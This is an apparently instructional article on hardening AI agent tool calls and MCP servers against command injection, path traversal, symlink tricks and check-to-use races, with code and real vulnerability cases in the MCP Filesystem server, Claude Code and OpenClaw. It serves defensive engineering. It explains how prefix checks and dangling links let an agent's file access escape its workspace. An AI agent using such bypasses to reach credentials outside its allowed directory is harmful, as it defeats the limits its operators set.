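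The host can also validate arguments before sending the call to the server. Validating against the server's advertised schema catches the model's mistakes but gives little protection against a careless server, whose schema may be as loose as the first one above. For an important tool, the team can write a stricter schema and store it with the approved fingerprint of the tool's definition. When the server changes the definition, the fingerprint check fails and somebody has to review both schemas. The host should also treat a server's schema as untrusted input, since a malicious one can exhaust memory or contain a pattern that is extremely slow to match. The July 2026 revision of MCP added rules for references between schemas and resource limits for keywords that combine them.

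### Faults in tool handlers

An argument can satisfy its schema and still do damage when the tool's handler (the function that runs the call) uses it carelessly. The flaws that Sun and colleagues looked for in MCP servers fall into three classes:

| Class | The fault in the handler | The correction |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | It inserts an argument into a shell command | Start the program directly with a list of arguments |
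| Server-side request forgery | It lets an argument choose the address of an outgoing web request | Compare the parsed host with a whitelist, including after redirects |
| Path traversal | It opens a path without resolving it first | Require the canonical path to lie within the workspace root |

The scanner treats every handler parameter as untrusted and flags any whose value can reach one of these dangerous operations without a suitable safeguard on the way. A second pass identifies the tool that contains the flaw so that later test prompts can target it.

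In these tests, Sun and colleagues confirmed 106 flaws using only arguments that fit the types the tools declared, so type checks alone couldn't have stopped them. They had obtained 67 CVE identifiers for their findings by the time they published. One flaw was in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a computer. Its file-writing tool inserted the path into shell commands without validating or escaping it, and those commands ran with administrator rights. Anyone who could influence the path could therefore run commands as the administrator inside bytebot's isolated container.

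A strict pattern like the one for `write_file` would probably have blocked this, because it excludes characters a shell treats specially. But the handler would still be unsafe, and the flaw would be exposed again as soon as somebody relaxed the pattern to allow spaces or quotation marks. The better fix is to write the file with the programming language's own file functions, which don't need a shell.

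In a comparison with two existing scanners, Sun and colleagues report no false alarms for their system, against 24.6% to 43.1% for the others, largely because their system reports a flaw only after triggering it. The rates of missed flaws are more informative, at 7.7% for their system and between 63.8% and 73.1% for the other two. For a team that vets MCP servers, a clean scanner result is weak evidence that the handlers are safe.

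### Replacing a command string with typed parameters

Many agents need to run command-line programs, but a schema can do little to restrict the free-form string that a tool like `run_command` takes. A pattern that permits every useful command will also permit harmful ones, and a list of forbidden words fails as soon as somebody writes the same command differently.

A better design begins with the task. Suppose the example agent needs to see how a file has changed, which `git log` can show (git is the usual program for tracking versions of source code). Instead of `run_command`, the team writes a tool for that one purpose:

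```python
def show_history(path, count, options):
    argv = [
        "/usr/bin/git", "log",
        f"--max-count={int(count)}",
        *options,
        "--", path,
    ]
    return subprocess.run(
        argv, cwd="/srv/agent/work",
        capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=10,
    )
```

The list `argv` is an argument vector, a sequence of separate strings that Linux passes to the program unchanged, so a space or semicolon in `path` remains part of the path. A shell would instead receive one string, split it into words and give some characters a special meaning. Escaping those characters can also work, but the developer has to do it correctly everywhere a value enters a command. The guarantee is weaker on Windows, where programs receive a single command line and split it themselves.

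The program, git, and its subcommand are constants. If the model could choose the subcommand, it could use the same tool to delete branches or send code to another server. Specifying the full path to git prevents the system from running another program with the same name. The environment variables and configuration that git reads need to be controlled as carefully, particularly if the agent can write to the directory that holds them.

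Options need a whitelist as well. Options of pre-approved programs have led to code execution in released agent products. The schema for `show_history` should therefore define `options` as a list whose items can only be `--oneline` or `--stat`, both of which affect how git prints the history. A list of forbidden options is a poor substitute, since a program may accept several spellings of one option and gain new ones with an update. `count` is an integer from 1 to 50. (The code converts it with `int` because JSON Schema also accepts 5.0 as an integer, and git might not.)

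The two hyphens before `path` mark the end of the options, so git reads whatever follows as a path even if it begins with a hyphen. The pattern for `path` also protects programs that don't support this marker, because it requires the first character to be a letter, a digit or an underscore. It also excludes the colon, which git treats specially at the start of a path even after the marker.

Once a path guard is in place, the agent can make 40,000 different calls, one for each combination of the 200 workspace files from the earlier example, the 50 possible counts and the four settings of the two options. They all print part of the project's history, so the team can review that behaviour once, which would be impossible for every string that a shell would accept.

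Limiting an agent to tools with fixed parameters makes it less flexible. It can't search the history for a word, for example, until somebody adds a parameter for it. A team that uses an agent for varied system administration may find that it keeps needing new tools, and may have to keep the shell and confine it through the operating system instead.

### What a schema cannot express

A schema's verdict depends only on the schema and the input. Dusseault and colleagues explicitly forbid validation keywords from considering anything else. In the notation for guards, a schema check satisfies

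$$g(n, a, s) = g(n, a, s') \quad \text{for all states } s \text{ and } s'$$

JSON Schema's standard keywords can't express some rules. For example, they can require an end date whenever there is a start date, but they can't require the end date to be later. A separate guard can compare the dates in a few lines of code and is still deterministic.

Other rules depend on the current state. A shopping tool might return a basket identifier for the model to use in later calls. A pattern can check the identifier's form, but not whether the basket belongs to the current user. Model Context Protocol describes such an identifier as a name and advises servers with authentication to check the caller's authorisation on every call. Whether the agent may write to a file can also depend on the state, such as whether a release is in progress.

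For the coding agent, the schema's most pressing gap is that it doesn't check where a path leads. The path `tests/notes.txt` satisfies every line of the tighter schema, but if `tests` is a symbolic link to `/srv/agent/work_keys`, the call writes to that directory, which the agent must never touch.

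## Deciding whether a path lies inside the workspace

A path guard has to resolve a path to its actual location before comparing it with the workspace root, because paths that look different can lead to the same file and paths that look almost the same can lead to different directories. Many developers compare the text of the paths instead. This is simpler and gives the right answer for ordinary paths, so testing can easily miss the mistake.

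The model usually sends a relative path such as `tests/test_login.py`, and the guard first joins it to the workspace root. Joining alone doesn't keep the path inside the workspace. If the argument is an absolute path, such as `/srv/agent/work_keys/deploy.key`, Python's join function discards the root and returns the argument unchanged, according to the *os.path* documentation.

### Four versions of the check

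The following code compares the joined path with the root in four ways, from the weakest to the strongest:

```python
ROOT = "/srv/agent/work"
full = os.path.join(ROOT, path)

# String prefix
full.startswith(ROOT)

# Prefix with a trailing separator
full.startswith(ROOT + "/")

# The same, after removing parent references
os.path.normpath(full).startswith(ROOT + "/")

# Components of canonical paths
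Path(full).resolve().is_relative_to(Path(ROOT).resolve())
```

Suppose the workspace contains an entry `shared`, which is a symbolic link to `/srv/agent/work_keys`. A developer may have created it for convenience. Git also stores symbolic links, so an outside contributor's branch can bring one into the workspace. The four checks then give these verdicts:

| Argument from the model | String prefix | Prefix with separator | Parent references removed | Canonical components |
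|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tests/test_login.py` | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| `/srv/agent/work_keys/deploy.key` | Allow (wrong) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| `tests/../../work_keys/deploy.key` | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) | Refuse | Refuse |
| `shared/deploy.key` | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) | Refuse |

The string-prefix check compares only the first fifteen characters, which the workspace and its sibling share. Adding a slash to the prefix fixes this, because the sibling has an underscore in that position. But the check then rejects the workspace root, so a tool that lists the top directory would stop working. The usual fix is to allow a path that equals the root or begins with the root followed by a separator.

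After the join, `tests/../../work_keys/deploy.key` begins with the workspace path, but its parent references (`..`, meaning the directory above) lead outside the workspace. `normpath` removes each parent reference along with the directory name before it, leaving `/srv/agent/work_keys/deploy.key`, which correctly fails the comparison. The strict schema for `write_file` would have accepted this argument because it contains only permitted characters.

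No text-only check can catch `shared/deploy.key`, because the text doesn't show that `shared` is a symbolic link. `resolve` looks up each component in the file system and returns the canonical path, which is the absolute path with all parent references and symbolic links resolved. For this argument, `resolve` again returns `/srv/agent/work_keys/deploy.key`.

The last check also compares whole components, the names between the slashes, instead of characters. If the canonical root has the components $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and the canonical path has $p_1, \dots, p_m$, then

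$$\text{contained} \iff m \ge k \text{ and } p_i = r_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k$$

The root's components are (`srv`, `agent`, `work`) and the path to the key begins with (`srv`, `agent`, `work_keys`), so they differ in the third component. A path equal to the root passes the check without a special case.

Teams that write MCP servers in Python can use `safe_join`, a function in the *path_security* module of the official Model Context Protocol Python library, instead of building this themselves. It resolves the root, refuses arguments that are absolute or contain a null character, joins and resolves the path, and then compares components. According to the module's documentation, the result holds only at the moment of the check. A server's handlers still have to call the function and open the path it returns.

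Refusing every absolute path is stricter than containment requires. If an error message includes `/srv/agent/work/tests/test_login.py`, the model may well send that path back, and the canonical check would correctly allow it. However, a rule against absolute paths is easy to explain to the model in a refusal.

The canonical check also blocks some links that developers want. For example, a project may link to a shared package cache outside the workspace, which the agent then can't read. The team can explicitly add the cache as a second, read-only root and keep refusing all other links that lead outside.

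### The same fault in two released products

The MCP project publishes a Filesystem server as one of its reference implementations. The user lists the directories that an AI application may access, and the server is supposed to refuse everything else. Until July 2025, it compared a request with the list in this way, according to Cymulate, the security company whose researcher Elad Beber reported the fault:

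```javascript
allowedDirectories.some(dir => normalizedRequested.startsWith(dir))
```

This is the string-prefix check from the table. A corrected condition is:

```javascript
allowedDirectories.some(dir =>
  normalizedRequested === dir ||
  normalizedRequested.startsWith(dir + path.sep))
```

`path.sep` is the operating system's separator, a slash on Linux and a backslash on Windows. Another server, whose source is shown on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, uses this comparison but handles the root `/` separately. If someone lists `/` to permit the whole file system, adding a separator gives `//`, and the check would refuse almost every path.

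The server's faulty function had already dealt with the harder part. It removed parent references and resolved symbolic links, but then applied the same prefix comparison to the resolved path. Resolving a path in the sibling directory doesn't help, because its canonical form still begins with the same characters. (The function also mishandled errors, a separate fault that the same release fixed.)

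Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a post by a security researcher who found the fault independently, describes how a user who followed the server's instructions and listed `/mnt/finance/data` as an allowed directory also gave the model access to `/mnt/finance/data-archived`. People often name a copy by adding a suffix to the original name, so directories like this are probably common, although neither report gives a count.

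Beber reported the fault on March 30, 2025, and the fix came out on July 1 as version 2025.7.1. Under the older version numbering, Cymulate gives 0.6.3 as the first fixed version, while GCVE's public record, *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), gives 0.6.4. The record lists a severity of 7.3 out of 10 and, as of July 2, 2025, no known exploitation. In Cymulate's test, the model eventually flagged that the directory wasn't on its list and that this might be a vulnerability, but the server had already granted the access.

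Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the same kind of fault in versions before 0.2.111. It was meant to limit file access to the current working directory, usually the project where the user started it. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54794 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, it matched path prefixes instead of comparing canonical paths. Exploiting this required a directory whose name began with the working directory's name, or the ability to create one, and a way to get untrusted content into the model's context, which a file in the repository can provide.

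NVD lists GitHub's severity score of 7.7 for this fault, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) lists 9.1 under an older version of the scoring system. The lower score reflects that the attack needs particular conditions and some user involvement, while the higher one assumes no user involvement. The lower score seems more realistic insofar as the sibling directory must already exist. GitLab credits Beber with this report as well and says that users with automatic updates received the fix.

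### Parent references after a link

Removing parent references as text assumes that the directory above `shared` is the directory that contains the entry `shared`. The operating system doesn't make that assumption. On Linux it works through a path from left to right and replaces each link with its target before it continues. For the argument `shared/../config.json` it proceeds as follows:

| Component | Where the operating system is afterwards |
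|---|---|
| Joined root | `/srv/agent/work` |
| `shared` | `/srv/agent/work_keys` |
| `..` | `/srv/agent` |
| `config.json` | `/srv/agent/config.json` |

Suppose the workspace `/srv/agent/work` contains a symbolic link, `shared`, that points to a directory outside it. Given the path `/srv/agent/work/shared/../config.json`, `normpath` removes `shared/..` and returns `/srv/agent/work/config.json`, which is inside the workspace. A guard that checks this result allows the call, but a tool that opens the original path follows the link and reads a file outside the workspace. Python's documentation warns that `normpath` can change the meaning of a path that contains symbolic links.

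Simplifying a path as text can also make the guard refuse a legitimate call. Suppose `docs` is a link to `/srv/agent/work/manual/en`. The operating system follows `docs/../../README.md` to the README at the top of the workspace, but the guard reduces the same argument to `/srv/agent/README.md`, which is outside the workspace.

The guard should therefore resolve the original path without normalising it first. If it calls `normpath` and then `realpath`, the link is removed from the text before `realpath` runs. The MCP Filesystem server used that order, but avoided this mismatch for existing files because it returned the resolved path for the tool to open. The order matters if a guard only returns a verdict and the tool opens the original argument. According to Python's documentation, Windows and Unix differ somewhat in how links and later components interact, so a test on Windows doesn't establish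 how the guard will behave on Linux.

For tools that delete or rename, the guard should resolve the parent directory and leave the last component as it is, because an operation like `delete_file` removes a symbolic link without touching its target. If the guard resolved the last component too, it would refuse to delete a stray link like `shared`, which somebody may want the agent to clean up. Passing the fully resolved path to the tool would be worse, because the tool would delete the target instead of the link.

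### Resolving the root as well

Suppose an administrator moves `/srv/agent` to `/data/agent` on a larger disk and leaves a link in its place. The request for `tests/test_login.py` now resolves to `/data/agent/work/tests/test_login.py`. If the guard compares that path with the literal text `/srv/agent/work`, it refuses every file in the workspace. The same thing happens on a Mac when a test workspace is under `/tmp`, which is a link to `/private/tmp`.

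These refusals don't expose anything, but a guard that blocks all work puts pressure on developers to loosen or disable it. Comparing the unresolved request with the unresolved root would stop the refusals but let links through again. Resolving both paths stops the refusals without weakening the check. The Dart programming language's MCP server changed in this direction in May 2025, when *Be more flexible about roots by comparing canonicalized paths* (MacDonald, 2025) replaced its earlier comparison.

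A program can resolve the root once at start-up or again for every call, as `safe_join` does. Resolving it once is more predictable, but the agent needs a restart after a move like the one above. Resolving it on every call picks up the move without a restart, but it also picks up any change the agent makes to the root, so the agent's account shouldn't be able to rename the workspace root or replace it with a link.

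### Files that do not exist yet

`write_file` must be able to create files, and a file that doesn't exist has no canonical path to look up. The guard can resolve the nearest parent that exists and append the remaining components. If the agent calls `write_file` on `tests/new/test_signup.py` and the directory `tests/new` doesn't exist, the nearest existing parent is `tests`. The guard resolves `tests`, appends `new/test_signup.py`, and compares the result with the root.

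The difficult case is a dangling link, a symbolic link whose target doesn't exist. Suppose `notes.txt` in the workspace links to `/srv/agent/work_keys/notes.txt`, which doesn't exist yet. Python's `exists` function returns false for a dangling link, so a guard that uses it would treat `notes.txt` as a new name in the workspace and allow the call. The write then follows the link and creates the file in the credentials directory, outside the workspace.

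GitLab's *GHSA-mgrq-9f93-wpp5* (2026) describes this fault in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The first write through a link whose target did not yet exist could pass the workspace check and create a file outside the workspace. Only the first write gets through, because afterwards the target exists and the link resolves normally. A test that creates the target file first would therefore miss the fault.

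The complete guard for the example agent resolves existing and new paths with the same function:

```python
ROOT = os.path.realpath("/srv/agent/work", strict=True)
PATH_FIELDS = {
    "read_file": ["path"],
    "write_file": ["path"],
    "show_history": ["path"],
    "run_tests": [],
}

def canonical(path):
    current, missing = os.path.join(ROOT, path), []
    while True:
        try:
            os.lstat(current)
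            break
        except FileNotFoundError:
            current, name = os.path.split(current)
            if name in ("", ".", ".."):
                raise ValueError("cannot resolve path")
            missing.append(name)
    existing = os.path.realpath(current, strict=True)
    return os.path.join(existing, *reversed(missing))

def check_path(name, arguments, state):
    if name not in PATH_FIELDS:
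        return REFUSE
    for field in PATH_FIELDS[name]:
        path = canonical(arguments[field])
        if os.path.commonpath([ROOT, path]) != ROOT:
            return REFUSE
    return ALLOW
```

`lstat` examines a link rather than its target, so the loop stops at a dangling link. `realpath` in strict mode then raises an error because the target is missing. The chain has to refuse the call on every such error.

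The loop also rejects parent references in the missing part of a path. The guard can't resolve `new/../../work_keys` while `new` doesn't exist, and a tool that creates missing directories could end up outside the workspace. Docs.rs' *aptu-coder 0.18.3*, the published source of a Rust package with file-editing tools, uses a similar loop but starts again from the workspace root when it meets such a reference, which also keeps the result inside. Refusing seems better, though, because the model then gets an error for the bad path, whereas after a reset the tool may write to a file that nobody named.

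`PATH_FIELDS` lists each tool's path arguments, and the guard refuses calls to any tool missing from the table. A tool that moves files would have two entries, for the source and the destination. If a guard checks only the source, the agent can move a file out of the workspace, and if it checks only the destination, the agent can move a credential in and then read it.

In Python 3.14 and later, a single call to `realpath` with the `ALLOW_MISSING` setting can replace most of `canonical`. The call permits missing files, raises all other errors, and returns a path without any links. Unlike `canonical`, it follows dangling links to their missing targets. This is still safe because the comparison then refuses targets outside the workspace and allows those inside.

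The default setting of `realpath` is less suitable. When it hits an error, such as a loop of links or a directory it lacks permission to read, it appends the rest of the path unchanged, so the result may still contain links. `Path.resolve`, which appears in the four-version comparison and in `safe_join`, has the same default. This is usually harmless because the tool hits the same error when it opens the file, but that relies on the guard and the tool failing in the same places. Python added `ALLOW_MISSING` in response to a vulnerability in 2025.

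### Functions that only compare text

The names of library functions are a poor guide to which of them read the file system. In Python, the relevant ones behave as follows:

| Function | What it works on | Follows links |
|---|---|---|
| `startswith` | Characters | No |
| `os.path.commonprefix` | Characters | No |
| `os.path.commonpath` | Components | No |
| `is_relative_to` | Components, with `..` treated as an ordinary name | No |
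| `os.path.normpath`, `os.path.abspath` | Text, with `..` removed | No |
| `os.path.realpath`, `Path.resolve` | The file system | Yes |

`is_relative_to` is not a sufficient check on its own. Called on an unresolved path, it returns true for `/srv/agent/work/../work_keys/deploy.key`, because the first three components match and it doesn't interpret `..` as the parent directory. Gale (2024), in *GH-99334*, added a note on this to Python's documentation. The function is correct in the canonical check only because `resolve` has run first. Anyone switching to JavaScript may misread `path.resolve` in Node.js, which only manipulates text. The function that follows links is `fs.realpath`.

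Python's `os.path.commonprefix` has caused the most trouble because it compares paths character by character. For `/usr/lib` and `/usr/local/lib` it returns `/usr/l`, which isn't a directory. Larson (2026), in *Deprecate confusing APIs like os.path.commonprefix()*, dates the function to February 1991 and writes that it has led to security faults even in programs with code written to prevent them. One such program was pip, Python's standard package installer. In *Use os.path.commonpath() instead of commonprefix()*, Larson (2026) replaced `commonprefix` with `commonpath` in the check that pip runs when it unpacks a package. Python is now deprecating `commonprefix` because it so easily leads to path traversal vulnerabilities.

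A host that checks calls before sending them to an MCP server on another machine can't resolve links in that machine's file system, so it can only check the path as text. Model Context Protocol's module offers a function for this situation that goes through the path's components and counts the depth. An ordinary name adds one, a parent reference subtracts one, and the function reports a problem if the count falls below zero. It correctly accepts `a/../b` and `1.0..2.0`, both of which a search for two dots would reject. It misses links and absolute paths, a limitation documented in the module, so the server still needs the full check.

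### Upper case, accents and Windows paths

On a typical Linux file system, `work` and `Work` are separate directories, while Windows and macOS normally treat them as the same one. Exact comparison is safe on all three systems, because at worst the guard refuses a valid path when the model capitalizes the root differently. Lower-casing both paths before comparing them is dangerous on Linux, because a guard for `/srv/agent/work` would then also accept files in the separate directory `/srv/agent/Work`.

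Rules that forbid a path have the opposite weakness, because they can miss the same path written in a different case. Suppose a rule forbids the agent from writing to `.git/config` inside the workspace. On a Mac, `.GIT/config` is the same file, but an exact comparison with the forbidden name doesn't match it. Python's `normcase` function doesn't help, because it changes case only on Windows. Strict resolution on Windows also converts a path to its stored case. The document converter all2md, which has an MCP server, relies on this conversion for its directory check.

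A more robust method is to compare directories by identity instead of by the spelling of their paths. Python's `samefile` does this by checking whether two paths have the same device number and index number. The guard can start at the canonical path's nearest existing directory and compare it, then each of its parents, with the workspace root until it finds a match or reaches the top of the file system. This adds a few file system lookups per call, which take very little time compared with the model's response.

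Accented letters raise a similar problem. Unicode can represent é as one character or as an e followed by a combining accent, and the two look identical on screen. Linux treats them as different names, while macOS treats them as the same. If a guard on Linux converts a path to one form and the tool opens the other, the guard may check a different file from the one the tool opens. Some conversions also turn full-width dots and slashes into ordinary ones, so converting a path after the check can create a parent reference. The example agent avoids these problems because its schema permits only unaccented letters, but this means it can't edit a file called `résumé.txt`.

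Windows has many more ways to write a path:

| Form | Meaning | Where a simple check goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `C:\keys` | A fixed location on drive C | The join discards the workspace root |
| `C:keys` | Relative to the current directory on drive C | It isn't absolute, but can still leave the workspace |
| `\keys` | From the top of the current drive | Python 3.13 and later don't class it as absolute |
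| `\\server\share` | A directory on another computer | A check for drive letters misses it |
| `PROGRA~1` | A short alias for a longer name | It doesn't match a rule for the long name |
| `notes.txt.` | The same file as `notes.txt` | It doesn't match a rule for `notes.txt` |
| `notes.txt:extra` | A second stream of data in the file | It doesn't match a rule for `notes.txt` |
| `NUL`, `COM1` | Devices, with no file behind them | The path appears to lie in the workspace |

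Windows also accepts both kinds of slash, so splitting a path at only one of them gives the wrong components. `safe_join` rejects the first four forms on every operating system, which occasionally means rejecting a harmless identifier such as `x:y` because it looks like a path on drive X. Resolving the path replaces the short aliases. Python 3.13 added the function `isreserved` for the last three forms, but according to its documentation it only approximates the rules, which change between Windows releases. A strict character pattern is probably easier to maintain. It can exclude colons and backslashes and forbid a dot or space at the end of a name, but the device names still need a separate list.

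`commonpath` raises an error when the paths are on different drives, and the guard has to treat that error as a refusal.

### Decoding before the check

A path can arrive encoded. Some MCP servers receive file paths as part of web addresses, where `%2e` stands for a dot and `%2f` for a slash. A guard that checks only the encoded text misses the parent reference in `%2e%2e%2f`, which becomes `../` if the tool decodes it after approval. JSON has its own escapes, so a gateway that searches the raw message for two dots can also miss a pair that appears only after parsing.

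Decoding therefore belongs with the other conversions that run once, before the first guard. A second pass can turn harmless text into a slash. Decoding until nothing changes doesn't solve this either, because a Linux file may be named `100%25.txt`, and the guard would then check a different name from the one the user meant.

A tilde at the start of a path stands for the user's home directory, but only if a program expands it, and Python's file functions don't do this automatically. If the tool expands the tilde but the guard doesn't, the guard checks a directory named `~` inside the workspace while the tool opens the home directory. The right order is to expand the tilde before checking the path, as the MCP Filesystem server did. Environment variables such as `$HOME` work in a similar way. An agent rarely needs either, so refusing both is simpler.

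The guard and the tool must also resolve relative paths from the same directory. If the guard joins a path to the workspace root but the tool opens it from the process's current directory, the guard can check one file while the tool opens another. Each tool in the example must therefore join its path to `ROOT` too.

### Second names that resolution doesn't reveal

A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file. Unlike a symbolic link, it doesn't redirect to another path, so `realpath` has nothing to resolve. If somebody creates a hard link in the workspace to `deploy.key`, the link's canonical path lies in the workspace, and the guard allows the agent to read the file. Git doesn't store hard links, but a test script or a program that unpacks an archive can create one.

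Linux administrators can also make a directory appear in a second place with a bind mount. This doesn't show in a canonical path either, and according to Python's documentation, its function for finding mount points can't reliably detect bind mounts within one file system. Creating a bind mount normally requires administrator rights, so it is more likely to come from a careless container configuration than from the agent.

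The guard could refuse files with more than one name, but some package managers use hard links for almost everything they install, so the agent would lose access to many harmless files. Putting the workspace on its own file system is cleaner, because hard links can't cross between file systems.

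## Making sure the file that was checked is the file that is used

The path guard approves a path as text, and the tool then opens the file at that path in a separate step. If another program changes the file system between the two steps, the same path can lead to a different file. This interval is the check-to-use gap, and security researchers usually call the fault TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use".

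### How the target can change after approval

Suppose the workspace contains an ordinary directory called `reports`, and the agent calls `write_file` on `reports/notes.txt`. With made-up times, the call could go like this:

| Time | Guard and tool | Another process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 µs | The guard resolves the path to `/srv/agent/work/reports/notes.txt` | |
| 20 µs | The guard allows the call | |
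| 30 µs | | Replaces `reports` with a link to `/srv/agent/work_keys` |
| 50 µs | The tool opens the approved path and writes to `/srv/agent/work_keys/notes.txt` | |

The guard's verdict was correct when it gave it. It ran in a state $s_1$ in which the path led into the workspace, and the tool ran in a later state $s_2$ in which it didn't:

$$g(n, a, s_1) = \text{allow}, \qquad g(n, a, s_2) = \text{refuse}$$

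The other process could be a test that `run_tests` left running in the background, or a second tool call that the host runs in parallel. Such changes can also come from programs that unpack archives containing links, or from containers that give untrusted code access to part of the file system (Neil, 2025, *Traversal-resistant file APIs*).

In the current example, a malicious test gains little from the gap, because it runs under the same account as the tools and could write to `work_keys` directly. The gap matters more once the team confines the tests to the workspace, because a confined test can then use the file tool, which has broader access, to reach files that the test can't open itself.

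Another process can exploit even a fifty-microsecond gap between the check and the use by repeatedly swapping the directory back and forth. If a swap falls into the gap in 0.1% of calls, the chance that at least one of 1,000 calls goes wrong is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. If the dispatcher waits for a person to approve the call, the gap lasts seconds or minutes.

### Passing the canonical path to the tool

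The guard `check_path` returns only whether the path is allowed, so the tool has to join the original argument to the root and follow any links again. It's better to give the tool the canonical path that the guard computed. If somebody redirects a link in the original argument after the check, the tool still uses the path that was checked, because the canonical path doesn't contain that link.

But the canonical path is still text, so when the tool opens it, the operating system looks up every component again, including any directory that has been replaced by a link since the check. The path in the timeline was already canonical, but the write still went to the wrong directory. Neil shows the same fault in a short program that resolves all links, checks the result and opens the resolved path.

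Most Unix systems have an option, `O_NOFOLLOW`, that makes opening fail if the path is a link. According to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, the reference page for a newer way of opening files, this option covers only the final component, so it would miss the replacement in the timeline, which is in the middle of the path. Repeating the check just before opening leaves less time for a replacement but doesn't prevent one. A program can also open the file first and then check what it opened. That works for most reads, but for writes the check comes too late, because opening a file can already create it or erase its contents.

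### Opening files relative to a directory handle

A directory handle is a reference that the operating system gives a program when the program opens a directory. The handle stays attached to that directory even if somebody renames it or puts something else in its place. A file tool can open the workspace root at start-up, keep the handle, and later have the operating system open `reports/notes.txt` starting from there, with the restriction that the path lookup must not leave the directory. The operating system looks up the path, enforces the boundary and opens the file in one operation, so the tool receives an open file and never needs the path again.

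A directory handle alone doesn't enforce the boundary. According to Go's proposal for its own version of this mechanism, `openat`, the standard Unix call for opening a file relative to a handle, still accepts absolute paths, parent references and links that lead outside the directory.

Linux 5.6 added `openat2`, whose `RESOLVE_BENEATH` flag makes the call fail if any component of the lookup isn't beneath the starting directory. In the timeline, if the swap happens before the lookup reaches `reports`, the kernel finds a link that leads outside and returns an error. If the swap happens later, the kernel is already in the original directory and opens the right file.

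Parent references are harder to handle because another process can move a directory while the lookup is inside it, changing its parent. If the kernel can't rule out an escape this way, the call returns a separate error, and the caller may try again. A dispatcher should limit retries and then refuse the request.

`RESOLVE_BENEATH` also rejects some harmless paths, because it refuses every absolute link, even one whose target is in the workspace. The link `docs` from the earlier example, which points to `/srv/agent/work/manual/en`, would stop working until somebody replaced it with a relative link to `manual/en`.

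FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent flag. It replaced an older one with a bug that, according to Linux man-pages, made it effectively insecure. The same page notes that the usual C library on Linux has no wrapper function for `openat2`, so a program has to make the system call directly. Python programs can get a stricter version of the same protection from `os.open`, which accepts a directory handle:

```python
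ROOT_FD = os.open("/srv/agent/work", os.O_RDONLY | os.O_DIRECTORY)
DIR_FLAGS = os.O_RDONLY | os.O_DIRECTORY | os.O_NOFOLLOW

def open_beneath(path, flags, mode=0o600):
    names = path.split("/")
    if any(name in ("", ".", "..") for name in names):
        raise ValueError("unsupported path")
    current = os.dup(ROOT_FD)
    try:
        for name in names[:-1]:
            child = os.open(name, DIR_FLAGS, dir_fd=current)
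            os.close(current)
            current = child
        return os.open(names[-1], flags | os.O_NOFOLLOW, mode,
                       dir_fd=current)
    finally:
        os.close(current)
```

The function opens the path one component at a time, each relative to the directory it has just opened. Because every step looks up a single name, `O_NOFOLLOW` now applies to the whole path. The function refuses absolute paths because they begin with an empty component, and it never follows `..`. But the agent can't use any symbolic links in the workspace, even harmless ones, and the function doesn't work on Windows, where Python's `os.open` doesn't accept a directory handle.

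Tools that delete or rename files need handles as well. Python's `os.unlink` accepts a handle for the file's parent directory, and `os.rename` accepts one for the source's parent directory and one for the destination's.

### Ready-made versions in Go and Rust

Go's standard library has included this protection since version 1.24. A program opens a directory as an `os.Root`, whose methods refuse any path that leaves that directory. They allow parent references and links that stay inside it, so `a/../b` works. Here too, absolute links are not allowed, according to Go's source documentation.

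The protection depends on the platform. On Unix, `os.Root` uses the `openat` family of calls. On Windows, it holds open a handle that prevents anyone from renaming or deleting the root directory, and it rejects device names such as `NUL`. Go programs compiled to JavaScript use the file functions of Node.js, which don't include `openat`, and Neil warns that `os.Root` is then open to races again. Tool servers written directly in JavaScript use the same file functions, so they need a native module or an operating-system sandbox to close the gap.

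`os.Root` lookups with many path components can be much slower than ordinary lookups, and parent references are slow to resolve. Neil suggests removing parent references from the path text before the lookup. As with `normpath`, this can change which file a path with links refers to, but `os.Root` still keeps the result in the workspace. The first version of `os.Root` couldn't rename files, but Neil lists this as a planned addition. For Go programs that need more control, the library *filepath-securejoin* also returns an open file instead of a checked path, and it uses `openat2` on kernels that support it.

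In Rust, the `Dir` type from the `cap-std` library works in a similar way. It protects against parent references, links and absolute paths that lead outside the directory. The docs.rs page for *cap-std 4.0.3* lists Linux, macOS, FreeBSD and Windows as supported. According to sunfishcode, who introduced the library, the handle is necessary even in a language as strict as Rust because other programs can change files at any time, and Rust's type system has no control over them.

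| Mechanism | What it refuses | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Any step outside the root, all absolute paths and links | Linux 5.6 and later, with an equivalent in FreeBSD 13 |
| Go's `os.Root` | Paths and links that leave the root, all absolute links | Unix and Windows, with weaker protection on some other targets |
| Rust's `cap-std` | Paths and links that leave the root | Linux, macOS, FreeBSD and Windows |

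The path guard is still useful with any of these. It can refuse a bad call before a person has to look at it, and it can return a message to the model that identifies the boundary the path crossed, whereas the operating system returns only an error code.

### Hard links, mount points and special files

A hard link to a file outside the workspace gets past all three mechanisms, just as it gets past the path guard. Once the tool has an open file, though, it can ask the operating system about that file directly:

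```python
def require_plain_file(fd):
    info = os.fstat(fd)
    if not stat.S_ISREG(info.st_mode) or info.st_nlink != 1:
        raise PermissionError("not a plain file with a single name")
```

`fstat` examines the open file rather than its path, so swapping the file at that path later can't redirect the check. For writes, the tool should open the file without the option that empties it, run this check, and only then erase the old contents.

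This check also rejects harmless hard links, so a separate file system for the workspace remains the better protection. For writes, the tool can instead create a new file in the same directory and rename it over the old one. This replaces only the workspace's directory entry and does not change the contents of the file outside.

Blocking lookups that cross mount points requires a separate flag, `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`, which makes `openat2` fail if the lookup enters another mounted file system, including a bind mount. Linux man-pages advises making the flag configurable unless it serves a specific security purpose, because many people use bind mounts for legitimate reasons. `os.Root` allows lookups to cross mount points. Neil explains that it defends against things an ordinary user can create, such as links, but not things that require administrator rights.

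Linux also has magic links, which look like symbolic links but lead directly to an object such as another process's open file. They exist mainly under `/proc`, and a magic link inside a container may lead to an object outside it. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks them, but the Linux man-pages recommend also setting `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` because this may change. `os.Root` doesn't block device files or special files under `/proc`.

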